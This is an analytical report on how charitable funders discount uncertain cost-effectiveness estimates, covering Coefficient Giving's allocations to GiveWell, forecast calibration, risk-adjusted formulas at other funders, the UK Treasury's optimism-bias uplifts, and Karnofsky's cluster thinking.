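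Some of the gap would exist even if neither side were biased. Coefficient Giving funds the projects that its own estimates favor, so those estimates are too high on average, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. A second analyst who hadn't chosen the projects would usually produce lower estimates. The effect should be largest for policy and research grants, because their estimates contain the most error. But Coefficient Giving's estimates were also slightly higher than GiveWell's for GiveWell's own grants, which went through a similar selection. This suggests that Coefficient Giving's methods also produce higher estimates in general.

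### The $175 million and $1 billion allocations

The new fudge factor substantially affected GiveWell's funding. In 2023, Open Philanthropy expected GiveWell's weakest grants to fall up to 30 percent below Open Philanthropy's own bar. It warned that the $300 million might be its last large commitment if the gap turned out to be real and lasting. GiveWell did not expect Open Philanthropy's support to continue past 2025.

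By December 2025 the gap had closed. One minor reason was that GiveWell had raised only $307 million from other donors in 2024 instead of the $421 million it had projected, so it couldn't fund as many good programs without help. The main reason was that Coefficient Giving had changed the conversion between the two units in GiveWell's favor by 44 percent, in two steps:

- The fudge factor rose from 1.18 to 1.6, and 1.6 ÷ 1.18 is about 1.36.
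- Coefficient Giving gives health 25 percent more weight relative to income than GiveWell does. It had assumed that half of the benefits of GiveWell's grants came through health, and it raised that to 77 percent after reviewing a sample. The adjustment for health therefore went from 1 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 1.125 to 1 + 0.25 × 0.77 = 1.1925, an increase of 6 percent.

Multiplying 1.36 by 1.06 gives 1.44. After this change, 9x in GiveWell's units equaled about 2,000x in Coefficient Giving's, which was its bar. Under the old conversion, a 9x program would have been worth about 1,390x, or 30 percent too low.

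Coefficient Giving then committed $175 million for 2026. It aimed to give slightly more than its calculation suggested, because it suspected that it favored its own work and because GiveWell can learn from results more easily than most of Coefficient Giving's own programs can. The two people who wrote the announcement disagreed about whether diversification was a further reason. Coefficient Giving still warned against taking the estimates literally. It quoted GiveWell's view that estimates for speculative work depend so heavily on uncertain assumptions that they are hard to use for comparing approaches.

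Coefficient Giving lowered its bar to 1,000x in July 2026, which it calculated was equivalent to about 4.5x in GiveWell's units. GiveWell's bar was 6x, or about 1,330x in Coefficient Giving's units. The weakest program GiveWell would fund therefore looked a third better than the weakest one Coefficient Giving would fund, and moving money to GiveWell would do more good. Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion. If GiveWell doesn't lower its bar further, Coefficient Giving will consider raising its own or giving GiveWell more.

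The conclusion depends on whose estimates one trusts. The table converts GiveWell's weakest grants using different fudge factors and leaves everything else the same.

| Fudge factor | GiveWell's 9x in December 2025 (bar 2,000x) | GiveWell's 6x in July 2026 (bar 1,000x) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.11, trusting only Coefficient Giving | 1,390x | 930x |
| 1.18, the 2022 factor | 1,480x | 980x |
| 1.6, equal weight | 2,000x | 1,330x |
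| 3, trusting only GiveWell | 3,750x | 2,500x |

If Coefficient Giving had trusted only its own researchers, GiveWell's weakest grants would have fallen short of the bar both times. If it had trusted only GiveWell's researchers, those grants would have been about two to two and a half times as good as its own weakest grants, and it should have moved much more money. Equal weight is a reasonable compromise when nobody knows which group is more accurate, but it isn't based on a measurement of their accuracy.

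GiveWell expects that lowering the funding bar from 8x to 6x will allow about $90 million of grants in 2026 that it might not otherwise have made (*Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026). Most programs it funds have estimates well above 6x, so the bar affects only a small part of its funding.

The size of the allocation, and therefore the bar for speculative grants, also depended on a forecast of future giving. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) describes that forecast as the product of three very uncertain numbers: the value of some extremely volatile assets, the share of them that will soon go to philanthropy, and the share of that philanthropy that will go to global health and wellbeing. If each is typically off by a factor of 2, independently of the others, the product is typically off by a factor of about 3.3.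 Coefficient Giving thought the future money was as likely to be much larger than it expected as to be low or zero, and it preferred to act and correct course later.

### How well grantmakers predict results

Open Philanthropy's staff have recorded numerical forecasts about their grants since early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. A typical forecast gives a 70 percent chance that a group will have staff in two more European countries by a certain date. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) analyzed the results up to March 2022. By then, staff had made 2,850 forecasts, of which 1,345 were ready to score. They had marked 743 of these, 382 as true and 361 as false. The organization doesn't appear to have published an update since.

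The forecasts were fairly well calibrated, meaning that events happened about as often as staff predicted. The main exception was forecasts above 90 percent, which came true only slightly more than half the time. There were only eight of these, but if each had a 95 percent chance of coming true and they were independent, the chance of three or more failing would have been less than 1 percent. Forecasts of 70 to 80 percent also came true a little less often than predicted.

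Staff were much worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Prieto scored their forecasts with the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The staff scored 0.217, while untrained first-year volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, scored 0.21 on different questions. The staff's score was close to 0.25 because about half of the events happened, and the forecasts rarely separated those from the rest. On a measure of this ability that runs from 0 to 0.25, where higher is better, they scored 0.037. Staff usually spent seconds or minutes on a forecast, and Prieto wasn't sure that spending longer would be worth it.

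Long-range forecasts were no less accurate than others, possibly because staff avoided long-range questions that looked too hard. Only 13 percent concerned events four or more years away. The person who made a forecast usually also scored it, and could have scored unclear cases in their own favor. Another 487 forecasts were overdue for scoring, often because staff wait to score them until a grant comes up for renewal, so the 743 scored forecasts may not be typical.

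Forecasts below 10 percent are the most relevant to hits-based giving. They averaged 6 percent, and 12 percent of the events happened. If these had all been forecasts of success, staff would have underestimated their long shots' chances by half. But staff are asked to forecast bad outcomes as well as good ones, so some of the unlikely events may have been bad. The group may also contain as few as 40 forecasts.

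The published examples of predictions cover hiring, corporate pledges, renewals and similar milestones, not the good a grant did per dollar. A program officer could predict all of these correctly and still be wrong by a factor of 10 about what a success is worth. Coefficient Giving reports that many of its best grants turned out far above the bar, and it lists the movement to build more housing among its early bets that paid off. It also lists disappointments, such as its support for pandemic preparedness policy, where Congress or other bodies never authorized most of the proposed funding. It hasn't published anything comparing its original estimates for these grants with their results.

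## Risk discounts at other foundations and in government

Coefficient Giving's discounts for risk are mostly informal, but some other funders include a discount in their formulas. Staff at the Hewlett Foundation, the Rise Fund and the Global Innovation Fund estimate a project's probability of success and multiply its benefits by that probability. The British government instead raises cost estimates by percentages based on cost overruns in past projects.

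### Multiplying by a judged chance of success

The Hewlett Foundation's *Making Every Dollar Count* (2008) set out a method that the foundation, a large American grantmaker, called expected return:

expected return = (benefit × probability of success × foundation's contribution) ÷ cost

*Calculated Impact*, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, defines a grant's benefit as what it would achieve if everything went to plan and the foundation deserved all the credit. The contribution is the share of the credit the foundation deserves. The cost includes administration as well as the grant.

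Suppose a $1 million grant would raise farmers' incomes by $20 million if it worked. Staff think it has a 30 percent chance of working, credit the foundation with a quarter of the result, and expect to spend $100,000 on administration. The expected benefit is $20 million × 0.3 × 0.25 = $1.5 million, and dividing by the total cost of $1.1 million gives a return of $1.36 per dollar.

The formula has cut the benefit by more than 90 percent, but this only turns a best case into an expected value. It doesn't correct for errors in the guesses. If the real chance of success is 10 percent, the grant returns only $0.45 per dollar. Hewlett also accepted long odds, explaining in Alliance magazine that very high benefits can justify a venture with a small chance of success. Hits-based giving uses the same reasoning.

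The Hewlett Foundation tried the method in its Global Development Program in 2007, refined it in its Population Program, and used it in 2008 to plan its conservation work in the American West. By then the calculation was part of a broader planning process called outcome-focused grantmaking, which the foundation described as "a way of thinking about philanthropic decisions". *Making Every Dollar Count*, a summary by Atlantic Philanthropies, lists making assumptions explicit and treating programs consistently among the benefits. A funder can get both benefits from a very rough number.

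The Rise Fund, managed by the private-equity firm TPG, invests in companies it expects to both make money and do social good. It worked with the advisory group Bridgespan on the impact multiple of money, a measure that Harvard Business Review's *Calculating the Value of Impact Investing* introduced in 2019. Analysts use academic research to estimate the dollar value of a company's likely social effects. They then use a risk score to reduce that value for the chance that the effects won't happen, credit the fund with a share, and divide by the amount invested.

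For example, if a company's effects would be worth $500 million and the risk score is 50 percent, $250 million remains. A fund that claims 40 percent of this, or $100 million, and invests $20 million has a multiple of 5. A risk score of 25 percent would halve the multiple to 2.5. Rise expected a multiple of 5 from its investment in EverFi, an education technology company, according to ImpactAlpha's *Can we put a dollar value on impact*.

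TPG's *Impact Assessment* presents the multiple as one of the firm's current decision tools. Neither TPG nor Hewlett appears to have published a comparison of its risk figures with how often projects succeeded, so outsiders can't tell whether a score of 50 percent should have been 25 or 75.

### The Global Innovation Fund's forecasts

The Global Innovation Fund (GIF) is a nonprofit that backs early-stage ideas for helping poor people in developing countries. The Global Innovation Fund's *Practical Impact* (2019) gives its formula:

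practical impact = people who benefit in year 10 × benefit per person × probability of success

One unit is a benefit worth one year of a person's income. GIF discounts future benefits at 10 percent a year, so a permanent 10 percent raise also counts as one unit. A life saved counts as 50 units. Saving 20,000 lives is therefore worth a million units, the same as permanently raising a million people's incomes by 10 percent.

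GIF splits the probability of success into stages. For example, it funded a trial in Burkina Faso to test whether a radio campaign could increase the use of modern contraceptives. The trial could fail, or it could succeed without any government adopting the idea. If staff gave the trial a 50 percent chance of success, and gave adoption a 40 percent chance if the trial succeeded, the overall probability would be 20 percent. GIF calls such figures educated guesses. Its example of a long shot is a 10 percent chance, 10,000 times the 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe in this report's opening example.

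To estimate the impact of its whole portfolio, GIF simulates the investments 10,000 times. In each run, every project succeeds or fails at random according to its probability of success, and the other inputs vary between a minimum and a maximum. GIF can then estimate, for example, an 80 percent chance of more than 2 million units a year and a 20 percent chance of more than 8 million. This works well for errors that differ from project to project, but if staff are too optimistic about all the projects, the whole range of results will be too high.

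GIF recognized that enthusiasm could inflate its forecasts, so it planned to have colleagues challenge them, to update them as projects progressed, and to ask outsiders to review a sample. It considers the method of little or no use for a new technology without a clear application yet. Chomitz, GIF's chief economist, spent ten years developing the method. In *Introducing GIF's AI-powered impact modelling assistant* (2026), he describes it as "a tool for thinking" meant to get the order of magnitude right.

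### The UK Treasury's uplifts

Officials who propose a project tend to underestimate its cost and duration and overestimate its benefits, which the British government calls optimism bias. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the government's guide to appraising proposals, requires them to correct for this explicitly. They should base the correction on the average error in their own organization's past forecasts, or in those of similar organizations. If they have no such record, they can use the standard percentages in HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias*:

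| Type of project | Starting increase in capital cost | Target once risks are under control |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 24% | 2% |
| Standard civil engineering, such as most new roads | 44% | 3% |
| Non-standard buildings, such as specialist hospitals | 51% | 4% |
| Non-standard civil engineering, such as innovative rail projects | 66% | 6% |
| Equipment, software and "leading edge" projects | 200% | 10% |

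The starting figures come from Mott MacDonald's *Review of Large Public Procurement in the UK* (2002), which studied 50 large public projects from the previous 20 years. The engineering consultancy calculated each project's overrun as a percentage of the original estimate and averaged the results by project type. A building or civil engineering project counts as non-standard if it is innovative, mostly unique or especially complex, so officials add more when they have less experience with similar projects.

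The figures are old but still in use. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (June 2026) applies the 66 percent increase to an unusual engineering project, raising its estimated cost from £100 million to £166 million. Officials then find a risk that would add £30 million and spend £10 million to prevent it. The project's cost rises to £110 million and the allowance falls to £36 million, for a total of £146 million.

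Moran, a behavioral economist writing for the London School of Economics, argues that officials should not reduce the allowance in this way, because optimism also affects how they judge their own precautions. The Treasury asks for independent checks that the precautions are real. Still, an official who wants a project approved has a reason to find risks and declare them solved, since each risk declared solved brings the estimate closer to the original optimistic figure.

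Transport planners have more data and can choose how cautious to be. Flyvbjerg (2004), in *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning*, recommended adding 15 percent to a road's estimated cost for an even chance of staying within budget, or 32 percent for an 80 percent chance. For rail, the figures were 40 and 57 percent. This method, called reference class forecasting, predicts a project's overrun from the record of similar projects, so planners don't need to know why earlier estimates were wrong. The Department for Transport's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* lists honest optimism, deliberate misrepresentation and financial incentives as possible causes, and the same percentage corrects for all of them.

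The record also reflects some of the optimizer's curse, because it includes projects that governments chose only because someone had underestimated the cost.

It is less clear how well the policy works. The National Audit Office, which audits British public spending, found that over-optimism persisted in public projects despite the Treasury's guidance, but budgets might have been even less realistic without the percentages.

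### Costs are easier to correct than benefits

The Treasury's largest increase triples a project's estimated cost, which cuts its benefits per pound by two thirds. This is a much smaller discount than GiveWell applied to the deworming trial, where it counted only 13 percent of the income gain. A bigger problem for charitable funders is that the Treasury's percentages adjust only costs and construction times, while a grantmaker usually knows what a grant will cost and is unsure what it will achieve.

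Mott MacDonald also tried to measure benefits, but some of the original plans didn't say what benefits to expect, and most projects had no later review of whether they had delivered them. The consultants recorded an average shortfall of 2 percent for conventionally funded projects, based partly on interviewees' opinions, and concluded that they couldn't recommend a correction. Transport researchers later estimated typical benefit shortfalls as well as overruns, in a study that Fragkos and Guo describe in *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research*.

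Where officials have no data on benefits, the Treasury tells them to calculate how far the benefits could fall before the project stopped being worthwhile. In one of its 2026 examples, a project has benefits of £3.54 million and costs of £2.96 million, so it would break even if its benefits fell by about 16 percent. Officials then have to judge whether a shortfall of that size is likely.

The Treasury also lets decision makers be averse to risk, which Coefficient Giving does not do in principle. Another of its examples compares a new technology for reducing pollution with expanding an existing clean-up team. The technology has an expected net value of £60 million, give or take £20 million, and the expansion has one of £55 million, give or take £5 million. The Treasury rejects the technology in this example because it is riskier. In roughly the opposite approach to a funding bar, the Green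 Book also tells officials not to reject a proposal just because its ratio of benefits to costs is below a threshold, since some benefits have no price.

### Paying for evidence in stages

Development Innovation Ventures (DIV), a program at the American aid agency USAID, relied less on forecasts by making early grants small. It had three tiers, which Devex's *Q&A* describes as proof of concept, testing for scale, and scaling. Larger grants required more evidence. The Global Innovation Fund (GIF) has a similar system, with up to $200,000 for a pilot, up to $2 million for further testing, and up to $13 million for expansion.

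Suppose a fund with GIF's limits spends $20 million on 100 pilots. Ten succeed and receive $2 million each, and three of those go on to receive $13 million each. The fund has spent $79 million, about half of it on three ideas that have passed two tests. Giving all 100 ideas the full $15.2 million from the start would have cost $1.52 billion. With staged funding, an initial forecast only has to be good enough to justify a pilot. If the staff were far too optimistic and two pilots succeed instead of ten, they find out after spending $20 million.

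By 2022, DIV had received 11,762 applications and made 252 awards worth $172 million. Michael Kremer, whose Kenyan trial is the basis for the deworming estimates, helped create the program. Kremer, Gallant and colleagues (2022) estimated that DIV's early portfolio produced $17 of social benefits per dollar, according to USAID (2022). Kremer disclosed that he was DIV's scientific director and had helped develop some of the innovations. An earlier analysis, reported by the advocacy group USGLC, had found $5 per dollar.

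The researchers added up the benefits of a few very successful innovations and divided them by the cost of the whole portfolio, counting the benefits of the other projects as zero. This gives a minimum return, provided that the other projects did no serious harm and the benefit estimates for the successful ones are right. *Which Development Innovations Scale*, by Kremer and Thomas, reports that a handful of innovations with wide reach and large effects drive the returns on such portfolios. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, summarizes the researchers' argument as a case for judging the portfolio rather than each grant.

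The Global Innovation Fund (GIF) used the same approach for its early investments. Its *Social Rate of Return* (2023) compares the benefits of five innovations with the cost of all 38 and finds a return of $5 per dollar. That result depends heavily on one project. Of the $582 million in benefits that GIF credits to itself, $343 million comes from Development Media International, which runs radio campaigns on family planning. Without that project, the return would be about $2 per dollar.

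The result also depends on how a funder divides the credit. GIF claimed 65 percent of the radio project's benefits but only 10 percent of those from One Acre Fund, which serves small farmers. If it had claimed 10 percent of both, its overall return would have been about $2.50. A commenter on *Global Innovation Fund projects its impact to be 3x GiveWell* objected that GIF takes credit for ten years of later impact without sharing it with later funders. Chomitz replied that young ventures might well fail without the funding round GIF joins, and that GIF claims only its share of that round. That may be true of a particular venture, but if later funders reason the same way, the total credit claimed will exceed the good done.

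The Global Innovation Fund now estimates its return at around $9 per dollar, according to its *Introducing our 2025 Impact Report* (2026). An independent successor, the DIV Fund, continues DIV's work outside the government.

### Projects without precedent

To fit a discount to past errors, a funder needs similar finished projects, estimates recorded beforehand, and measured results. These were hard to get even for roads and hospitals. Mott MacDonald began with 80 projects and had enough information on only 50. The Treasury's most severe correction has some of the weakest evidence behind it. It applies to equipment and development, which includes the "leading edge" projects that nobody has tried before, and Mott MacDonald had less data on this category than on construction. The average overrun there was 214 percent, which the guidance rounds to 200, and a single project had a large effect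 on that average.

The problem is worse when successes are rare, because even 50 failures in a row would be consistent with a success rate of 6 percent, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million.

A funder also has to decide which past projects are similar, and this takes as much judgment as choosing a prior. For a plan to prevent engineered pandemics, the track records of medical research, policy campaigns and young organizations would each give a different discount.

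Funding in stages has a related limit. A trial can show whether a radio campaign changes how many people use contraceptives, but a pilot can't show that a project prevented a pandemic. The pilot might still show that a new detector works or that a government is willing to buy it.

Funders can still test part of a discount set by judgment. The Global Innovation Fund's *Prospective impact* separates the chance that a project meets its goals during the investment from the chance that it spreads afterward. Suppose a fund gave each of 40 projects a 50 percent chance of meeting its early goals, and only ten did. The fund would have good reason to halve similar forecasts in future. It would still be guessing at the chance that early success leads to the much larger benefit until some projects had had time to spread. If the benefit is protection against a catastrophe that never happens, the fund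 might never be able to test that guess.

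## Cluster thinking and limits on the weight of uncertain arguments

A funder that can't test a guess can still limit how much the guess affects its decisions. Karnofsky defended this practice in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* in June 2014, when GiveWell was beginning to compare malaria nets with causes as different as climate research and farm animal welfare. Sequence thinking means building a single model of the decision, making a best guess at each question in it, and accepting whatever conclusion follows. Cluster thinking means looking at the decision from several perspectives and weighing the conclusions they lead to against each other. A perspective can be a detailed calculation or the simple observation that similar plans have usually gone badly.

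A verdict's robustness limits how much weight it can get. Karnofsky describes robustness as roughly the odds that the conclusion would hold up given more information and a better model. A precise calculation isn't necessarily robust, since its conclusion can turn out to be wrong when someone notices a missing factor.

Cluster thinkers often also apply what Karnofsky calls regression to normality. The stranger the action an argument recommends, the more robust the argument has to be before they take it seriously. Unlike shrinkage, which moves a number toward a prior, regression to normality moves the decision itself toward what people ordinarily do, and a funder can apply it without producing a number.

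### Vaccines or space colonization

Karnofsky's example is a choice between two charities. Charity A vaccinates children against rotavirus. Charity B does basic research meant to improve the odds that people eventually colonize space. A sequence thinker estimates the lives each would save per dollar and then discounts the estimates:

| Reason for the discount | Charity A | Charity B |
|---|---|---|
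| Doubts about the estimate itself | 50% | 95% |
| Doubts about the organization | 50% | 75% |
| Experts seem to prefer Charity A | None | 80% |
| Charities like A have a better record | None | 95% |
| **Share of the estimate that remains** | **1/4** | **1/8,000** |

Charity B still ranks above Charity A if its raw estimate was more than 2,000 times A's, which is easy to achieve when the stakes are a future in space. Suppose A's raw estimate is one life saved per $4,000, which the discounts turn into one per $16,000. B spends $1 million a year and improves the odds of space colonization, which would be worth 10<sup>16</sup> lives, by one in a billion. B's raw estimate is then ten lives per dollar, and after all four discounts it is still one life per $800.

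A cluster thinker considers the same factors but chooses Charity A. The calculation for vaccines gives a good result and is fairly reliable, so it counts strongly for A. The calculation for space research gives a better result but is so uncertain that it counts only slightly for B. A also seems to be the better organization, experts seem to favor it, and charities like it have a better record. Each of these points is modest, but the cluster thinker is fairly confident in each, and B's enormous estimate can't outweigh them.

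This is too hard on Charity B in one respect, because it counts the organization, the experts and the track record against B twice. The cluster thinker's estimate already includes deductions for all three. A funder could avoid the double counting by leaving them out of the estimate.

### What the cap does

Cluster thinkers limit the weight they give an uncertain argument, however large the benefit it implies. They give no more weight to an uncertain argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty than to an equally uncertain argument that it is 10 times as promising.

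Giving the argument a very low probability would not limit its weight as a cap does, because a large enough payoff can offset any flat discount. Suppose one funder multiplies the claimed value of every argument of a certain kind by a 1 in 10,000 chance that it is right, and another never counts such an argument for more than 10 units. If the claimed value is above 100,000 units, the first funder will give the argument more weight than the second, and that weight will keep growing with the claim.

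| Claimed value | With a 1 in 10,000 chance | With a cap of 10 | Chance of being right that would justify the capped value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 10 | Certain |
| 100,000 | 10 | 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 billion | 100,000 | 10 | 1 in 100 million |

Karnofsky writes that cluster thinking can produce a decision without settling what the probabilities are, and that it doesn't turn uncertain probabilities into very low ones. He doesn't describe the cap as a probability, but a funder that wants to maximize expected value and uses this cap is acting as if a claim's chance of being right falls in proportion to its size. The cap is accurate on average only if claims of 100,000 hold up 1/10,000 as often as claims of 10. Nobody seems to have collected the data to check this.

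The cap on an argument's weight depends on how robust the argument is. In reply to a comment by Nick Beckstead, Karnofsky explained that extraordinarily uncertain arguments can matter only a little, moderately certain ones can matter a lot, and highly certain ones can matter overwhelmingly. He would pay $1 for a reliable 10 in N chance of saving N lives, even if N were a trillion and the chance of success only 1 in 100 billion. But he would refuse to pay $1 to a stranger on the street who promised to save N lives. The cap therefore limits the weight of unreliable estimates without ruling out gambles whose chances of success are tiny but well understood.

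Karnofsky applied cluster thinking to Nick Bostrom's well-known argument that the number of people who might live in the future is so large that it clearly outweighs every present concern. On the GiveWell blog, he wrote that he valued the far future highly but placed "only limited weight" on that argument. He thought that even someone who accepted it fully could have good reason to support more certain, shorter-term work.

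### The formal argument

Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, tried to show that careful reasoning with several models leads to something like the cap. He starts with two bets that each pay $100. One depends on a fair coin, the other on whether a little-known business goes public. An investor guesses that the business has a 60 percent chance of going public and cautiously lowers the estimate to 50 percent. Both bets have an estimated value of $50, but the second estimate is much more likely to change as the investor learns more. If the investor also has a poor record of picking businesses, that should count against the second bet and hardly at all against the first.

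In the formal version, each model gives an estimate e of an action's value. The investor then asks what the estimate would become if someone corrected the model and added whatever it lacks. The answer is a probability distribution with mean e and standard deviation u. If these distributions are normal and the models' errors are uncorrelated, then

combined value = (e₁/u₁² + e₂/u₂² + … + eₙ/uₙ²) ÷ (1/u₁² + 1/u₂² + … + 1/uₙ²)

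With two models, one of them the prior, this is the 2011 formula. A very uncertain model has a large u, so it gets little weight.

Giving an uncertain argument little weight does not cap its influence. As in 2011, a large enough claim still dominates the result unless its uncertainty grows with its size.

Karnofsky imagines a claim that a donation will save 10<sup>50</sup> lives. Some people reason that they aren't confident enough to put the chance below one in a million, so the expected benefit is at least 10<sup>44</sup> lives. He objects that this draws a confident conclusion from confusion. It also can't be a general policy, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive claims can't add up to more than 1, and a million claims with a one-in-a-million chance each would already reach that total. He would instead accept that a better model might give almost any answer from 0 to 10<sup>49</sup>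 lives. Such a wide range contains almost no information, so it should barely change what the funder already believed about charities in general.

Whether it does depends on how the funder combines the two distributions. Suppose general experience suggests that grants are worth at least 1, with a probability density that falls with the cube of the value, which gives a mean of 2. Suppose the distribution for the claim is flat on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 10<sup>49</sup>. Multiplying the two densities gives a combined mean of 1.5. Taking their geometric mean, which Karnofsky prefers because multiplication can count shared information more than once, gives about 113. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out in the comments on the GiveWell post that the geometric mean can fatten the tail in this way, and Jacob Steinhardt, who had designed the calculations, agreed. Still, raising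 the claim's upper limit tenfold adds only about 2.3 to the combined mean, so in practice the mean is nearly capped.

Karnofsky's *Worked example of the framework used in "Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty"* (2014) follows an investor, Alice, who can put $1,000 into a friend's plan for a smartphone operating system. She guesses that the company has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being worth $20 billion, which gives her stake an expected value of $20,000. The record of similar investors suggests $1,454, and the opinions of two friends suggest $500. Combining all three estimates gives the first row of this table, and only Alice's own calculation changes in the other rows.

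| Alice's own calculation | Combined median | Combined mean |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000, very uncertain | $960 | $5,289 |
| 10<sup>50</sup> dollars, far more uncertain | $896 | $5,310 |
| 80 percent sure of at least $10,000 | $6,569 | $11,674 |

Making the calculation absurdly optimistic and far less certain hardly changes the result, while making it more robust raises both figures. This supports Karnofsky's main point. But he based the page on medians and supplied the means only after Cotton-Barratt objected, and the two measures lead to opposite decisions in the first two rows. Alice loses a little of her $1,000 by the median, but her money grows more than fivefold by the mean, which is what someone maximizing expected value needs. Karnofsky considered the means unrealistically high because he had deliberately chosen distributions with extremely fat tails.

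Beckstead questioned the method and would instead have averaged the models' estimates, weighting each by the probability that its model is right. A grant with a 99 percent chance of being worth 1 and a 1 percent chance of being worth 100,000 would then have an expected value of about 1,001, and nothing limits how high that figure can go. Karnofsky replied that a funder's perspectives are usually overlapping ways of looking at one question, not rival theories of which exactly one is true. The case for the cap depends heavily on this point. Cotton-Barratt thought neither picture was quite right. If two confident models disagree wildly, one of them is probably badly wrong, and the funder should find out which.

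### Missing steps and impaired judgment

Karnofsky's informal arguments for cluster thinking are easier to assess. One is that a single mistake can make the conclusion of a long chain of reasoning badly wrong. The economist Robin Hanson had argued for cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later, using ten propositions that he considered 50 to 80 percent likely. Multiplying these probabilities gives a chance of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 9. If one of the propositions deserved a probability of 1 in 100,000 instead, the result would be at least 50,000 times too high. A general discount of 90 or 95 percent would still leave it at least 2,500 times too high, but a cap on the argument's weight would limit the effect of the error.

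Karnofsky expects such mistakes to make unusual actions look too good more often than too bad. That is plausible when every step in a chain must succeed, but a model can also leave out benefits or other routes to success, and GiveWell's own adjustments for malaria nets in Uganda raised the estimate overall. The researcher Carl Shulman suggested in the comments that enormous estimated gaps between causes often come from looking for the largest possible gains in only one. For example, someone might count future generations when assessing space research but not when assessing vaccines. A sequence thinker can correct that by treating both causes alike, without any cap. Karnofsky agreed that this would narrow the gaps, but thought the results would still depend on extremely uncertain guesses.

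Another argument concerns people who know their judgment is impaired. Someone drunk may think of a clever reason to jump from a height. Adjusting their reasoning for drunkenness doesn't help much, because they are still drunk when they choose the adjustment. A fixed rule against doing anything strange and dangerous, whatever the argument, is safer. Karnofsky makes a similar point about people who do obvious harm now for a speculative benefit later. He thinks the worse the harm, the more robust their case should be.

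The analogy works best for rules that people set in advance, while sober. A funder that chooses the level of a cap after seeing a proposal relies on the same judgment the cap is meant to guard against. Most funders' judgment is also less impaired than a drunk person's, though Karnofsky warns that people easily overestimate how rational they are.

### What forecasting research supports

Karnofsky also argued that successful forecasters combine several models and don't let an extreme one dominate. He cited the election forecaster Nate Silver, who worries when his predictions differ radically from his competitors', and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that good forecasters borrow from many points of view.

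Later research mostly agrees that combining helps. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 50 years of work and concluded that combining forecasts usually beats picking the best one, and that simple equal weights are hard to improve on. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) used software to analyze the reasons people gave for their forecasts in geopolitical tournaments. Forecasters who grappled more with conflicting perspectives were more accurate, but the correlations were modest. They were 0.20 in one dataset and 0.28 in another, accounting for about 4 and 8 percent of the variation in accuracy.

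Averaging works because the squared error of an average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts, minus a term for how much they disagree. If two people give an event a 60 and a 90 percent chance and it happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, or 0.085 on average. The squared error of their average forecast, 75 percent, is 0.0625. The average always does at least as well as a typical member of the group, but it may do worse than the best one, as it does here. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), AI models and people ranked 30 Kickstarter projects by how much money they would raise, and no combination beat the best single model. This is only a weak objection to combining models, because a funder usually can't tell in advance which of its models is best.

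Combining perspectives also helps more when they make different mistakes. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for the best way to combine five forecasts from a pool of five AI systems. The hardest system to replace ranked third in accuracy, but its predictions were unlike the others'. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that discussion improves the accuracy of groups of different AI models but not of groups of copies of one model. A second spreadsheet built on the same assumptions is probably less useful to a funder than a cruder check based on different ones.

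But this evidence supports combining estimates, which doesn't by itself justify a cap. If nine models value a grant at 1 and a tenth values it at 100,000, the mean is about 10,000 and the median is 1. Only the median, or an average that drops extreme values, works like Karnofsky's cap. Wang and colleagues found no consensus on whether the mean or the median is more accurate, though averages that limit extreme values look attractive when forecasts vary widely. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, the mean, median and trimmed mean of ten forecasts performed about equally well, and all did much better than a single forecast. Those forecasts were probabilities, which can't exceed 1, so the report provides little evidence about estimates that differ by a factor of 100,000.

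Karnofsky also believes that outside views, such as expert opinion and the record of similar projects, help predict effects that nobody has thought of, and GiveWell still held this view in 2023. The best recent test comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding forecasting record) predicted events related to global catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple outside views, that nothing would change and that current trends would continue. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's, but it was still no more accurate than assuming that current trends would continue.

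Expert and conventional opinion did much worse on AI. On average, superforecasters gave a 9.7 percent chance to the progress that occurred on four benchmarks, and experts gave 24.6 percent. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance to an AI system reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6 percent. A funder that leaned toward normality in 2022 would have underestimated how quickly AI was advancing. Funders also can't use the tournament to decide whose long-term views deserve more weight, because accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about existential risk.

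### Choosing and weighting the perspectives

Karnofsky gives no rule for deciding which perspectives to include, and the choice can determine the answer. Suppose a funder uses two models that give a grant values of 1 and 100, with equal uncertainty on a logarithmic scale. The geometric mean method gives a median of 10. Adding a slight variation of the first model, which also gives 1, lowers the median to 4.6, although the funder has learned almost nothing. Cotton-Barratt raised this problem and suggested keeping track of how independent the models are.

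Another commenter, Colin Rust, gave a version of the formula that allows for correlated errors. If ten equally uncertain perspectives have errors with a correlation of 0.5, together they carry less weight than two independent ones. In the vaccine example, experts may favor Charity A because similar charities have a good record, in which case the experts' opinion and the record would be largely the same evidence. But a funder would have to guess the correlations, as it does the formula's other inputs.

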